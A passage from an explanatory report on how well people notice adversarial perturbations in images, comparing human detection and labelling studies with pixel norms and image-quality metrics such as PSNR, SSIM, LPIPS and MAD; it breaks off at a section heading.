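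Less visible attacks usually fool networks less often, but the size of the drop varies. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffAttack fooled nine networks 51.1% of the time on average, against 83.4% for P2FA and 89.9% for Latent Transfer Attack. GI-FGSM, a descendant of the one-step attack, reached only 52.2%, even though its images were about as easy to spot as those of Latent Transfer Attack. Switching from GI-FGSM to DiffAttack would therefore lower the success rate by about one percentage point and make the attack much harder to detect.

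The measure also changes how to interpret the M-Attack-V2 results. Zhao and colleagues point out that 58% of the images at 16/255 pass a human check even when people are looking for perturbations, but this holds for viewers who almost never flag a clean picture. If the same viewers lowered their threshold until they flagged one clean picture in five, the theory predicts that they would catch about 84% of the perturbed pictures at 16/255 and 52% at 8/255. A content moderator who can send doubtful pictures for a second look could reasonably use that lower threshold.

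### Why the studies disagree

Reluctance to flag pictures explains some of the gap at 8/255 between the bird survey and the M-Attack-V2 study, but probably not all of it. With a d′ of 0.88, viewers could detect 80% of perturbed pictures only by also flagging 48% of clean ones. Viewers in the bird survey almost never flagged pictures with perturbations of 1/255, so they can hardly have flagged half of the clean ones. If they flagged 10% to 20% of clean pictures, their d′ at 8/255 was about 1.7 to 2.1. This is close to the value for M-Attack-V2 at 16/255, so the disagreement would shrink to roughly a factor of two in the perturbation budget.

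The attack itself probably accounts for much of what remains. In a second study, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255. They told the viewers that exactly half of the pictures were perturbed, although all of them were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. People picked 84% of the AnyAttack images, 54% of the SSA-CWA images, 32% of the M-Attack-V2 images and 30% of the M-Attack images. The instructions fix the average at 50%, so these percentages are not detection rates. But the viewers, the task and the budget were the same for all four attacks, so the spread is good evidence that images with the same ε can differ greatly in visibility.

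Part of this spread arises because attacks don't use their whole budget. Every attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 steps, but M-Attack changed values by about 8 steps on average, M-Attack-V2 by 10, AnyAttack by 14 and SSA-CWA by 15. People picked M-Attack and M-Attack-V2, which changed the pictures least, less often than the other two. The pattern of the noise must matter too, because people picked AnyAttack far more often than SSA-CWA, even though SSA-CWA changed the pictures slightly more.

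A comparison with the bird survey supports the same conclusion. At 16/255, M-Attack-V2 changed pixel values by more than 8 steps on average, while the strongest perturbation in the bird survey could change any value by at most 8. Viewers still flagged M-Attack-V2's images only about half as often.

It is less clear which patterns are hard to see. Shaar and colleagues designed Latent Transfer Attack to avoid fine, grainy noise. It alters a compressed code of the picture, which part of an image generator then decodes, so its perturbations are mostly smooth, broad variations that follow the objects in the scene. But viewers spotted its images about as reliably as the grainier ones from GI-FGSM. Smoothness alone evidently doesn't hide a perturbation strong enough to fool nine networks 90% of the time.

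Seeing examples beforehand probably helped the viewers in the bird survey, because the examples showed the same kind of noise they were looking for, at both ends of the range. But examples don't guarantee good detection. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, workers on an online platform also saw an unaltered and an attacked face before they began. With perturbations of 10 to 12 brightness steps, the majority verdict on a face was right only 47% of the time. The attacked face in their example had a perturbation of 50 steps, which may have led them to look for something much coarser than the perturbations in the test.

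The bird survey gave viewers another advantage. Each photograph appeared in five versions, so viewers could compare a picture from memory with its other versions, including the original, instead of judging it only on its own. Four in five pictures were perturbed, which may also have made viewers more inclined to answer "perturbed" as the survey went on, whereas the M-Attack-V2 study used equal numbers of perturbed and clean pictures.

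Image size is a weaker explanation. The bird photographs measured 224 by 224 pixels, not much smaller than the 299 by 299 competition photographs that Zhao and colleagues started from. Whether people notice a perturbation depends on how large the picture appears to them, and people who take a survey online choose their own screen and viewing distance.

The content of the pictures may matter more. *Hide and Seek* (2022) found high detection rates for most attacks when pictures had a simple foreground and a clean background, whatever the type of perturbation. Bird photographs often have smooth sky, water or blurred leaves behind the bird, where noise is easy to see. This is a plausible reason for the high detection rates in Redgrave and Czajka's survey, but they used only bird pictures, so their results can't test it.

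A blank ballot bubble has an even simpler background, yet the election experts accepted 16/255, most likely because the bubbles were printed. Kamal and colleagues scanned the printed bubbles and compared the perturbations with the digital ones. For L∞ attacks, the two typically differed by 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 16/255, which is as large as the perturbation budget. The experts therefore saw a heavily distorted version of the perturbation.

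Printing also weakened the attack on some classifiers. Two of the four, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, misclassified every test bubble under the digital 16/255 attack but classified every bubble correctly after printing and scanning. The other two, a simple linear model and a large network called CaiT, stayed vulnerable and classified only 58% and 54% of the printed bubbles correctly. So an attacker who relies on printing to hide the noise would have to check that the attack still works on paper.

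Only Zhao and colleagues' comparison of four attacks changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so the choice of attack is the best-supported explanation. Examples, repeated pictures, content and medium plausibly matter too, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

### What each study design can show

Researchers have put quite different questions to viewers under the general heading of imperceptibility. The design determines what a low detection rate means.

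| What viewers do | What the answers show |
|---|---|
| See one picture at a time, some of them clean, and say whether it is altered | Whether someone without the original can notice tampering |
| See two pictures and say whether they are the same | Whether the perturbation leaves any visible difference |
| See two pictures briefly and choose the more realistic one | Whether the altered picture looks less natural at a glance |
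| Choose the most altered pictures from a set | Which attack is easiest to see |
| Set an acceptable level as a panel | What strength specialists would let pass |

People detect perturbations more easily when they can see the original alongside. In *Hide and Seek*, people who saw both pictures side by side called them different 75.9% of the time, on average across all attacks. The rate dropped to 62.2% when knowledgeable viewers had to say whether a picture was "unnatural or malicious". For one group of attacks, it fell from 72.9% side by side to about 50%, both in that experiment and in a third one with the same question. The question's wording changed along with the display, so these drops don't measure the effect of the original alone. Detection also varied by attack, from 17.8% to 99.1% in the experiment with knowledgeable viewers.

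Comparisons with the original need a false-alarm rate too, because people sometimes report a difference between two identical pictures. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) describes a way to measure this. Viewers saw two pictures in sequence and judged whether they were the same. Each perturbed picture and its clean version were shown in four orders: perturbed then clean, clean then perturbed, perturbed twice, and clean twice. A viewer who always gave the same answer, or guessed at random, would therefore be right half of the time. Every ten trials, the researchers also showed two obviously different pictures to check that people were paying attention.

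Brief forced-choice tests were used earlier in this field. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced stAdv, an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. It searches for small shifts that together fool the network, and penalises differences between the shifts of neighbouring pixels so that the picture bends smoothly. Like shifting a photograph by one pixel, this can be a large change by L∞ or L2 that people hardly notice, so Xiao and colleagues relied on human viewers instead of a pixel budget.

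The study borrowed its test from research on generating images. An altered photograph and its original appeared side by side for two seconds, and the viewer then had unlimited time to decide which looked more realistic. In total, 93 people gave 2,740 answers, about five for each pair. They chose the altered picture in 47.01% of trials, with a stated margin of 1.96 points. Viewers who saw no difference in realism would be expected to choose it 50% of the time.

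A forced choice has its own formula for d′, because the viewer compares two impressions instead of holding one against a threshold. The viewers chose the original in about 53% of trials, which gives

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\cdot z(0.53) \approx 0.1$$

This is far below the values for the yes/no studies, but comparing the attacks by this number is unfair because viewers had only two seconds to look and were asked about realism. Someone who noticed a slightly bent bicycle wheel might still not have known which version was the original. Xiao and colleagues concluded that their images were almost indistinguishable from natural ones, and the study supports this for a quick look by people who don't know what to search for. It does not show that the images would pass a longer inspection by viewers who had seen examples of the bending.

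By contrast, viewers who know that many of the pictures are perturbed, and who examine each one only to check for that, probably detect more than people who come across the same picture in a news feed. The detection rates from the bird survey and the M-Attack-V2 study therefore better indicate what an alert inspector would catch than what an ordinary viewer would notice. The alert inspector is the right comparison for a system like the one Redgrave and Czajka have in mind, in which a human operator watches for attacks.

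The way researchers combine answers can also change the result. The face-recognition study had 11 workers judge each picture as altered, unaltered or impossible to tell, and kept only the majority verdict. A majority is usually more accurate than its members. If each of 11 people is right 60% of the time in a choice between two answers, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 75% of the time. The study's figure for human accuracy is therefore the accuracy of the majority verdict, and it combines correct answers about altered and unaltered faces. When the budget for one attack, NES, increased from 10 to 16 brightness steps, the attack's success rate rose from 76.0% to 95.6%, and the majority's accuracy rose from 47% to 64%.

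## When a perturbation changes what people see in the picture

A photograph of a cat can be visibly speckled and still look like a cat, so the detection rates that Redgrave and Czajka measured don't show whether anyone mistook one bird for another. In naming tests, people say what the picture shows. These tests set an upper limit on perturbation strength, because if people also see a dog in the altered cat photograph, a model that answers "dog" has not been fooled in the intended sense.

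### Why label preservation limits the budget

Tramèr and colleagues express this limit with an imaginary labelling oracle, O, which gives each picture the name that people would give it, or the symbol ⊥ if they could not name it. In the broadest sense, an adversarial image is any picture made so that the model's answer differs from the oracle's. Nobody can compute O, so researchers use a shortcut. They check whether the model's answer changes within a budget and assume that people's answer does not. For a picture x with label y, this assumption can fail once the budget reaches

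$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

Here Δ is a perturbation and ‖Δ‖ is its size, so ε* is the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different object. If the perturbation budget is larger than ε*, a model that gives the same answer for every picture within the budget is wrong about at least one of them.

Some harmless changes are larger than some harmful ones, so choosing a budget below ε* for every picture doesn't solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 size of 19, and showed that random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Any L2 budget that allows the noise also allows the pineapple. They also cite work in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print, whereas random changes of that strength carry no meaning.

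A better measure of distance would have to place every picture of a cat closer to every other picture of a cat than to any picture of something else. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as classifying pictures perfectly, because anyone who had it could label a new picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

### Early tests with digits and road signs

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, recruited 349 people online to read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Their attack raised selected pixels to full brightness, and they measured distortion as the share of pixels changed. People correctly named 95.3% of unaltered digits, 90% of altered digits with distortion below 14.29% (about 112 of the 784 pixels), and 71% of those above that threshold.

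The attack usually stayed well below the threshold. It made the network classify a digit as the one the attacker chose in 97.1% of attempts, and the successful attempts changed 32 pixels on average. People read the altered digits about as well as unaltered ones when Papernot and colleagues changed pixel values by at most 70% of the brightness range.

In *Generating Adversarial Examples with an Optimized Quality*, Khormali, Nyang and Mohaisen (2020) tested a wider range of pictures. Their attack changes only a small share of the pixels and is designed to preserve measurable features such as edges. They showed 70 people ten adversarial images from each of four collections. Participants chose the correct label for 94.4% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, 92.5% of the digits, 88.8% of the clothing pictures and 73.6% of the German road signs.

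Khormali and colleagues attribute the low score for road signs to unfamiliarity. There were 43 possible labels, and 16 people did not finish that part. This is plausible, but they tested only adversarial images, so the perturbation may also have contributed. Papernot and colleagues tested unaltered digits, which gave them the baseline that this study lacks.

Tramèr and colleagues tried to change which digit people saw without changing the model's answer, whereas the two attacks above were designed to fool a network. Their program took a digit, found the most similar training digit of another class after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it as far as the perturbation limit allowed. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

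| L∞ budget | Made by the program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (about 77/255) | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 (102/255) | 37% | 88% |

These results undermined a defence that came with a mathematical proof. The proof guaranteed that the model would keep the correct original label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's images at that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the labels people gave the changed images only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but for changes this large it guaranteed that the model would keep labels that no longer fitted the pictures.

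Training a model to be more robust can make this kind of error more common. Among the program's images at 0.4 that people had relabelled, an undefended network gave the new label 51% of the time, while the five defended models gave it 8% to 27% of the time. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) notes that human tests have not yet covered a related case, in which a large change leaves the model's answer the same.

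### Brief viewing at 32/255

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues asked whether perturbations computed on neural networks could also push people towards a particular wrong answer. Nobody can calculate the gradient of a brain, so they used a transfer attack, computing each perturbation on ten networks at once. They first added a layer to each network that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze.

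Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast patterns that interrupted their view. They then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The short exposure caused mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so small influences on people's choices would show up. The perturbation limit was 32/255, which is large for a photograph.

As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation top to bottom before adding it to the picture. The flipped version had the same size and nearly the same statistics, but its details no longer lined up with the animal's outline or fur. They tested both versions on two networks they had not used to create the attack. The flipped perturbations changed the networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the unflipped ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the class and condition.

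People also made more errors with the unflipped perturbations. The same experiment appears as Experiment 1 in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a *Nature Communications* paper by some of the same researchers. The paper puts the difference in error rates at 4 to 9 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

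The flipped control shows that not just any noise of this size and general character would cause as many errors. But it does not show whether the perturbation made a cat look like a dog or only hid the parts that identify a cat. Viewers had only two labels to choose from, so they could not report seeing a third animal or nothing recognisable.

Another condition in the 2018 study addressed part of this problem. People saw, for example, an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" at 40/255 and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". Both answers were wrong, so hiding the aeroplane could not by itself favour either one. People still chose the attacker's target class more often than chance in all three groups of pictures.

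The perturbation may still have caused some of the errors in the main experiment by hiding parts of the picture. When 50 other people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they were wrong about 13.5% of the images with the unflipped perturbation and 8.9% of those with the flipped one. Most pictures therefore kept their label at a perturbation size of 32/255, as Elsayed and colleagues had intended. This supports their view that the perturbations fooled hurried viewers without turning the pictures into true examples of another class.

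### Small shifts in choice with unlimited time

In Experiments 2 to 4, Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255 and gave people unlimited time. In each trial, people saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given object. Both versions had the same original content, so that content could not determine the choice. The shifts in the table are 95% confidence ranges for how far choices moved from 50% towards the version the networks favoured.

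| Experiment | People | The two versions | Question | Shift from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat made more cat-like to the networks, and one made less so | Which is more cat-like? | 3–5 points |
| 3 | 396 | Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same perturbation flipped left to right | Which is more cat-like? | 5–7 points |
| 4 | 389 | Another object pushed towards "cat", and one pushed towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like, or more truck-like? | 5–7 points |

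Each experiment also used other classes, and the shift grew with the budget in all three. Even 2/255 had a small but reliable effect.

The experiments make up for one another's weaknesses. In Experiment 2, a perturbation could make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the photograph. Experiment 3 compares perturbations with the same size and statistics, but these may not be equally visible. In a follow-up test, people judged the unflipped versions more distorted, though Veerabadran and colleagues found that this did not explain the choices in Experiment 3.

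Experiment 4 is the most convincing because people chose differently between the same two pictures when the question changed. A general preference for the clearer or noisier picture can't explain that. Its weakness is that the question can seem absurd, as when neither of two omelettes looks much like a cat, and people may interpret it in different ways.

At 2/255 in Experiment 4, people chose the version favoured by the perturbation in 52% of trials, the rate expected if they followed the perturbation in 4% of trials and guessed in the rest. A network that had not been used to create the attack chose that version 85.3% of the time. When people had to say what a single picture showed, they made few errors even at 16/255. The perturbations therefore influenced which of two nearly identical pictures people chose, but usually didn't change what people said a picture showed.

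Veerabadran and colleagues worry that even a weak bias could matter if someone applied it to many people automatically. They suggest testing whether a perturbation could make a face look more trustworthy. Their experiments with animals and objects do not show whether it could.

The network used to compute the perturbation also matters. In Experiment 5, 396 people compared images made with two kinds of network at a perturbation strength of 16/255. They chose images from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly, more often than images from convolutional networks, which build up from small neighbourhoods. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and people's choices correlated weakly with the difference in edge strength.

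### Attacks on robust models can change the label

Perturbations computed on adversarially trained models affect people much more strongly than those computed on models without such training. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, computed attacks on ResNet-50 networks of both kinds. They asked 119 people to sort the images into nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab, after seeing each for 200 milliseconds.

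At an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category when the perturbation came from a suitably trained robust model. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary model had almost no effect. When the attack aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real picture from the target category, within the same budget, did not have this effect. The results changed little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

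The result shows that people are far more sensitive to some changes than to random noise of the same size, which Gaziv and colleagues found harmless to recognition up to an L2 size of about 30. It doesn't show that 90% of photographs would change category for people at the usual 8/255, because in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 size of 30 equals moving every value by almost 20/255.

A likely reason is that an ordinary network can be fooled by faint patterns that people ignore. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to those patterns, so an attack has to change features the network still uses, such as outlines and body parts, many of which people use too. However, perturbations typically had to be about twice as strong to affect people as much as they affected a similar robust network.

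The standard CIFAR-10 benchmark also produces such changes at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used AutoAttack on all 10,000 test pictures against a WideResNet-94-16, the same design as the most robust CIFAR-10 model listed earlier. The model misclassified 2,629 of the attacked pictures. Three members of the research team labelled those pictures without a time limit, and later labelled the clean versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can describe pictures, was a fourth labeller.

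Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image invalid when it no longer fits its original label. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. They call 39% of these deceptive, because most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. The others were ambiguous, with no clear object.

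| Result of the attack at 8/255 | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Network still correct | 7,371 |
| Network wrong, label still valid | 1,902 |
| Network wrong, image deceptive | about 284 |
| Network wrong, image ambiguous | about 443 |

More than a quarter of the network's apparent failures were on pictures whose original label no longer fitted. Removing those pictures raises its accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%. The correction should matter much less for undefended networks, which fail on nearly every picture at this perturbation budget, mostly because of perturbations that don't change what people see.

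If people correctly named every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately predicted from the results of many training runs that robust accuracy would reach only about 90% even with unlimited data and computing power. They take the close agreement as evidence that the benchmark can't be solved completely, since some of its "correct" answers are wrong. The agreement is suggestive, but the human figure comes from three people who knew the project, judging small pictures that are sometimes hard to recognize even without an attack.

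The network also misclassified about 630 of the 10,000 pictures before any attack, so the 2,629 failures include some that were difficult from the start. But the attack clearly made the pictures harder for people too, whose accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions. Each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%.

Gaziv and colleagues describe such changes as exposing a weakness in human perception, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues treat the images as faulty test items. These descriptions are compatible, because a small change that makes people see a bird instead of a frog can expose a weakness in human vision and also make it unfair to expect a model to answer "frog". People had unlimited time to view the CIFAR-10 images and still could not recover the original object, so time pressure can't explain their errors.

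### Checking whether the label has changed

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, later found similar cases when attacking another defence, a model that combines predictions from many of its layers and from several versions of a picture at different resolutions. At 8/255, the attack changed the model's answer from "house" to "road" for one picture and from "sea" to "mountain" for another. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of labels, mostly gave the same wrong answers, so these "successful" attacks also changed what people saw. Because the two pictures were selected, they can't show how often this happens.

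Fort's main finding was that an earlier attack, which appeared to have reduced the defence's accuracy almost to zero, had exceeded its perturbation limit. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds. Each round was supposed to stay within 8/255 of the original picture, but the program measured the limit from the previous round's output. The total change reached almost 16/255 after two rounds and about 31/255 after four, and could grow to 160/255. At that strength, noise overwhelmed the original picture. With the limit applied correctly, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. Measuring the final image against the original would have exposed the error without human viewers.

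People still have to judge whether a correctly limited perturbation has changed the label. Bartoldson and colleagues propose having people identify the invalid images so that benchmarks can leave them out. The list would need updating for new models, because AutoAttack computes a different perturbation for each one, so a picture that becomes invalid in an attack on one network may keep its label in an attack on another. Elsayed and colleagues note that if the aim is to fool people who have unlimited time, their answers can no longer serve as the ground truth, and researchers need some other way to establish what the picture shows.

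Robust networks can't yet replace people in relabelling images. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, on each of which two of four robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time, and their average had to be about half because every choice agreed with exactly one of the two competing networks. The more informative test used 17 other robust networks that weren't involved in creating the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

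## Image-quality formulas and how well they agree with human ratings

Viewer studies are slow and expensive, so most papers on adversarial images instead report a number computed from the pixels, often just the size of the perturbation. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found 27, each with more than 100 citations, that used pixel norms such as L2 and L∞ in their attacks. About half of the 27 used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no evidence that the norms match what people see.

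Engineers designed full-reference metrics to come closer to human judgement. Fezza and colleagues point out that the engineers mostly had compression, camera noise and faulty wireless transmission in mind, and that adversarial noise can have different properties.

### PSNR

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE): square the change in every pixel value, then take the average. It compares this average with the square of the full brightness range, on a logarithmic scale:

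$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a closer match. The changes of +6, 0, 0 and −8 in the earlier four-pixel picture give an MSE of 25 and a PSNR of 34.2 dB.

An L∞ budget sets a floor under the PSNR. If no value can change by more than ε steps, the MSE can't exceed ε², so the PSNR can't fall below 20·log₁₀(255/ε):

| Budget | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
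|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible PSNR | 48.1 dB | 42.1 dB | 36.1 dB | 30.1 dB | 24.0 dB |

Each doubling of the perturbation budget lowers the lowest possible score by about 6 dB. An image gets that score only if every value changes by the full budget. The one-step attack produces images that score close to this minimum, while attacks that change many values by less than the full budget produce images that score higher.

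For pictures of a given size, PSNR depends only on the L2 size of the perturbation, so it fails in the same cases. The faint haze and the glaring speck compared at the start of the report have almost the same L2 size, and both score about 30.1 dB. PSNR is also well known for failing on blurring, which changes the look of a picture a great deal but the L2 distance only a little.

PSNR also averages over the whole picture. If an attacker changes only a tenth of the pixels, the PSNR is 10 dB higher over the whole picture than inside the altered part. For example, a perturbation of 16/255 on a tenth of the picture can give a PSNR of 34 dB overall and 24 dB inside the altered part.

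### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two pictures window by window and averages the results. Sen and colleagues used windows 7 pixels wide. For one window of the original and the same window of the changed image, the score is a product of three fractions, which compare brightness, contrast and structure:

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{a+2mm'}{a+m^2+m'^2}\cdot\frac{b+2ss'}{b+s^2+s'^2}\cdot\frac{c+k}{c+ss'}$$

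Here m is the average brightness of the original window and s is the standard deviation of its pixel values, while m′ and s′ are the same two numbers for the changed window. The covariance of the two windows, k, is large when they are bright and dark in the same places. The constants a, b and c keep the fractions stable in very dark or very smooth windows. Identical windows score 1.

When every pixel changes by 8 brightness steps, PSNR is always 30.1 dB, but SSIM depends on the type of change and the image content. Brightening every pixel of a mid-grey window by 8 leaves contrast and structure unchanged and gives an SSIM of about 0.998. Randomly adding or subtracting 8 at each pixel, with equal probability, adds 64 to the window's variance but, on average, nothing to its covariance with the original. With the usual constants, this noise gives an SSIM of about 0.59 for a smooth patch of sky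 with a standard deviation of 4, and 0.98 for a patch of grass with a standard deviation of 40.

The gap between sky and grass is consistent with the higher detection rates for pictures with plain backgrounds. But SSIM compares windows in fixed positions, so it heavily penalises a slight shift or stretch of the picture, even if nobody would notice it.

### LPIPS and MAD

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares what the two images do inside a neural network. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced it after noticing that networks trained only to classify pictures were surprisingly good at predicting which pictures look alike to people. The calculation runs as follows:

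1. Feed both images through a classifier such as AlexNet or VGG, and record the internal values at several layers, usually five. Each layer yields a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each position, one number per channel.
2. Rescale the list at each position to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, and multiply each difference by a weight for that channel.
4. Square the results, add them up, and average over all positions in the layer.
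5. Add the averages for all the layers.

In symbols, with ŷ and ŷ₀ for the rescaled lists of the two images, w for the weights, and H and W for the height and width of layer l:

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert w_l\odot(\hat y^l_{hw}-\hat y^l_{0hw})\big\rVert_2^2$$

A score of 0 means the network detects no difference, and higher scores mean less similar images. The weights are based on the judgements of people who looked at a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. For VGG, this means fitting 1,472 weights and leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

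On six sets of such comparisons, people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Three classifiers without any fitted weights agreed with people 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for L2 and 63.1% for SSIM. This puts the classifiers roughly halfway between L2 and people. SSIM is more complex than L2 but did no better, partly because the tests included shifted and warped patches, which SSIM was not designed to handle.

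MAD ("most apparent distortion"), which Larson and Chandler published in 2010, combines two calculations. One estimates whether faint damage is visible, given the brightness and texture around it. The other measures how much obvious damage changes the local patterns in the picture. MAD gives the second calculation more weight as the damage gets worse.

### Two thresholds for invisibility

Some papers use a PSNR threshold to judge whether changes to an image are imperceptible. In *Empirical analysis of adversarial robustness in 3D Gaussian Splatting*, Kwon and Baek (2026) altered photographs to disrupt a program that builds a 3D scene from them. The altered photographs averaged 36.7 dB. Kwon and Baek concluded that the changes were imperceptible because this average was above 30 dB, which they take as the commonly accepted threshold.

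As calculated above, every perturbation within 8/255 passes the 30 dB rule, regardless of the attack or the picture. Yet viewers in the survey by Redgrave and Czajka spotted more than 80% of the altered photographs at 8/255. They also spotted most of them at 4/255, where the PSNR is at least 36.1 dB, so passing the rule is little indication of whether people will notice a perturbation.

The 30 dB rule can also rank attacks in the wrong order. M-Attack-V2 at 16/255 changed pixel values by about 10 steps on average, which puts its PSNR at 28 dB at most, below the threshold, yet viewers flagged only 42% of its images. The two studies differed in other ways, but a usable threshold would have to hold despite such differences.

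Kwon and Baek's figures show that an average over a whole picture can hide large changes. They set a budget of 16/255, or 0.063, but the largest change in each photograph averaged 0.187, which is about 48 brightness steps and three times the budget. Their method steers the perturbation towards objects in the foreground. If the changes are large there and small elsewhere, the picture as a whole can still have a good score of 36.7 dB.

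Nakajima, Maeda and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter rule in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples*, requiring a PSNR above 40 dB and an SSIM above 0.985. They took these limits from a study of lossy image compression. Their adversarial images, made with four attacks at 2/255, scored 43.3 to 44.6 dB on PSNR and 0.985 to 0.989 on SSIM.

Any perturbation of at most 2/255 meets this rule's PSNR requirement, because its PSNR is at least 42.1 dB. A perturbation that changes every value by 3/255 has a PSNR of 38.6 dB and fails. This roughly agrees with the bird survey, where the limit was between 2/255 and 4/255. The SSIM requirement is closer to a real test, since one of the four attacks scored right at the limit.

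Nakajima and colleagues rely too heavily on the rule. They paired attacked images with brain scans of people looking at the unaltered versions, assuming that a change people can't perceive would hardly alter their brain activity. Veerabadran and colleagues found that perturbations of 2/255 had a small but reliable effect on people's choices, so a score above 40 dB doesn't rule out an effect on the viewer.

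A threshold on SSIM also has to be very precise. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, as the budget of one attack rose from 10 to 16 brightness steps, the viewers' majority verdict became clearly more accurate, but a distance based on SSIM rose only from 0.013 to 0.020.

### Correlations over a very wide range of damage

Fezza and colleagues tested the metrics on adversarial images. They cropped 12 ImageNet photographs to 299 by 299 pixels and ran six attacks on the Inception v3 network, each at five strengths, which gave 360 images. The 18 viewers sat in a laboratory with controlled lighting, about seven picture heights from the screen, and graded the images on the five-grade scale described earlier.

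They then compared the mean opinion scores with 15 full-reference metrics and the three L norms. The linear correlation in the table measures how closely a metric's values match the scores after a flexible curve converts them to the same scale. The rank correlation measures only how closely the metric's ordering of the images matches the viewers' ordering. For both, a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

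| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that the L norms are unsuitable for measuring visible damage and that full-reference metrics should replace them. The result for L∞, the norm used for most published perturbation budgets, supports this, but the result for L2 does not, because its rank correlation with human ratings equals that of PSNR and is higher than those of 13 of the 15 metrics, including SSIM.

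L2 and PSNR had to tie in rank correlation because all the images were the same size, which makes PSNR a logarithmic rescaling of L2. Reporting both for such images measures the same thing twice. PSNR has the higher linear correlation because a curve from decibels to grades evidently fits better than a curve from raw distance.

The high correlations are largely due to the wide range of damage. Fezza and colleagues chose attack strengths to cover everything from imperceptible to very annoying. For the one-step attack, ε ran from 0.002 to 0.4, a factor of 200. For BIM, which repeats that attack, ε went up to 3, more than the full distance from black to white on either of the usual brightness scales (0 to 1, or −1 to 1). Almost any measure that grows with the perturbation will rank a barely altered photograph above a badly damaged one.

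A simple model shows the size of this effect. Suppose a metric predicts grades that vary from image to image with a standard deviation s, and that its errors have a standard deviation e. If the errors are unrelated to the predictions, the correlation with the viewers' grades is

$$r=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

MAD's typical error was 0.275 of a grade, and its correlation of 0.977 implies that s, the standard deviation of the predicted grades, was about 1.26. If the error stayed the same but the test included only images with predicted grades spread evenly between 4 (perceptible but not annoying) and 5 (imperceptible), s would drop to 0.29 and the correlation to 0.72. Under the same restriction, the correlation for L2, which had a typical error of 0.533, would drop from 0.914 to 0.48.

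These lower figures are illustrations, not measurements. The errors may well be smaller near the top of the scale, where viewers can agree that they see no distortion. But an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed works in this part of the scale, and the published correlations are much weaker evidence about it than they seem.

### Just-noticeable changes

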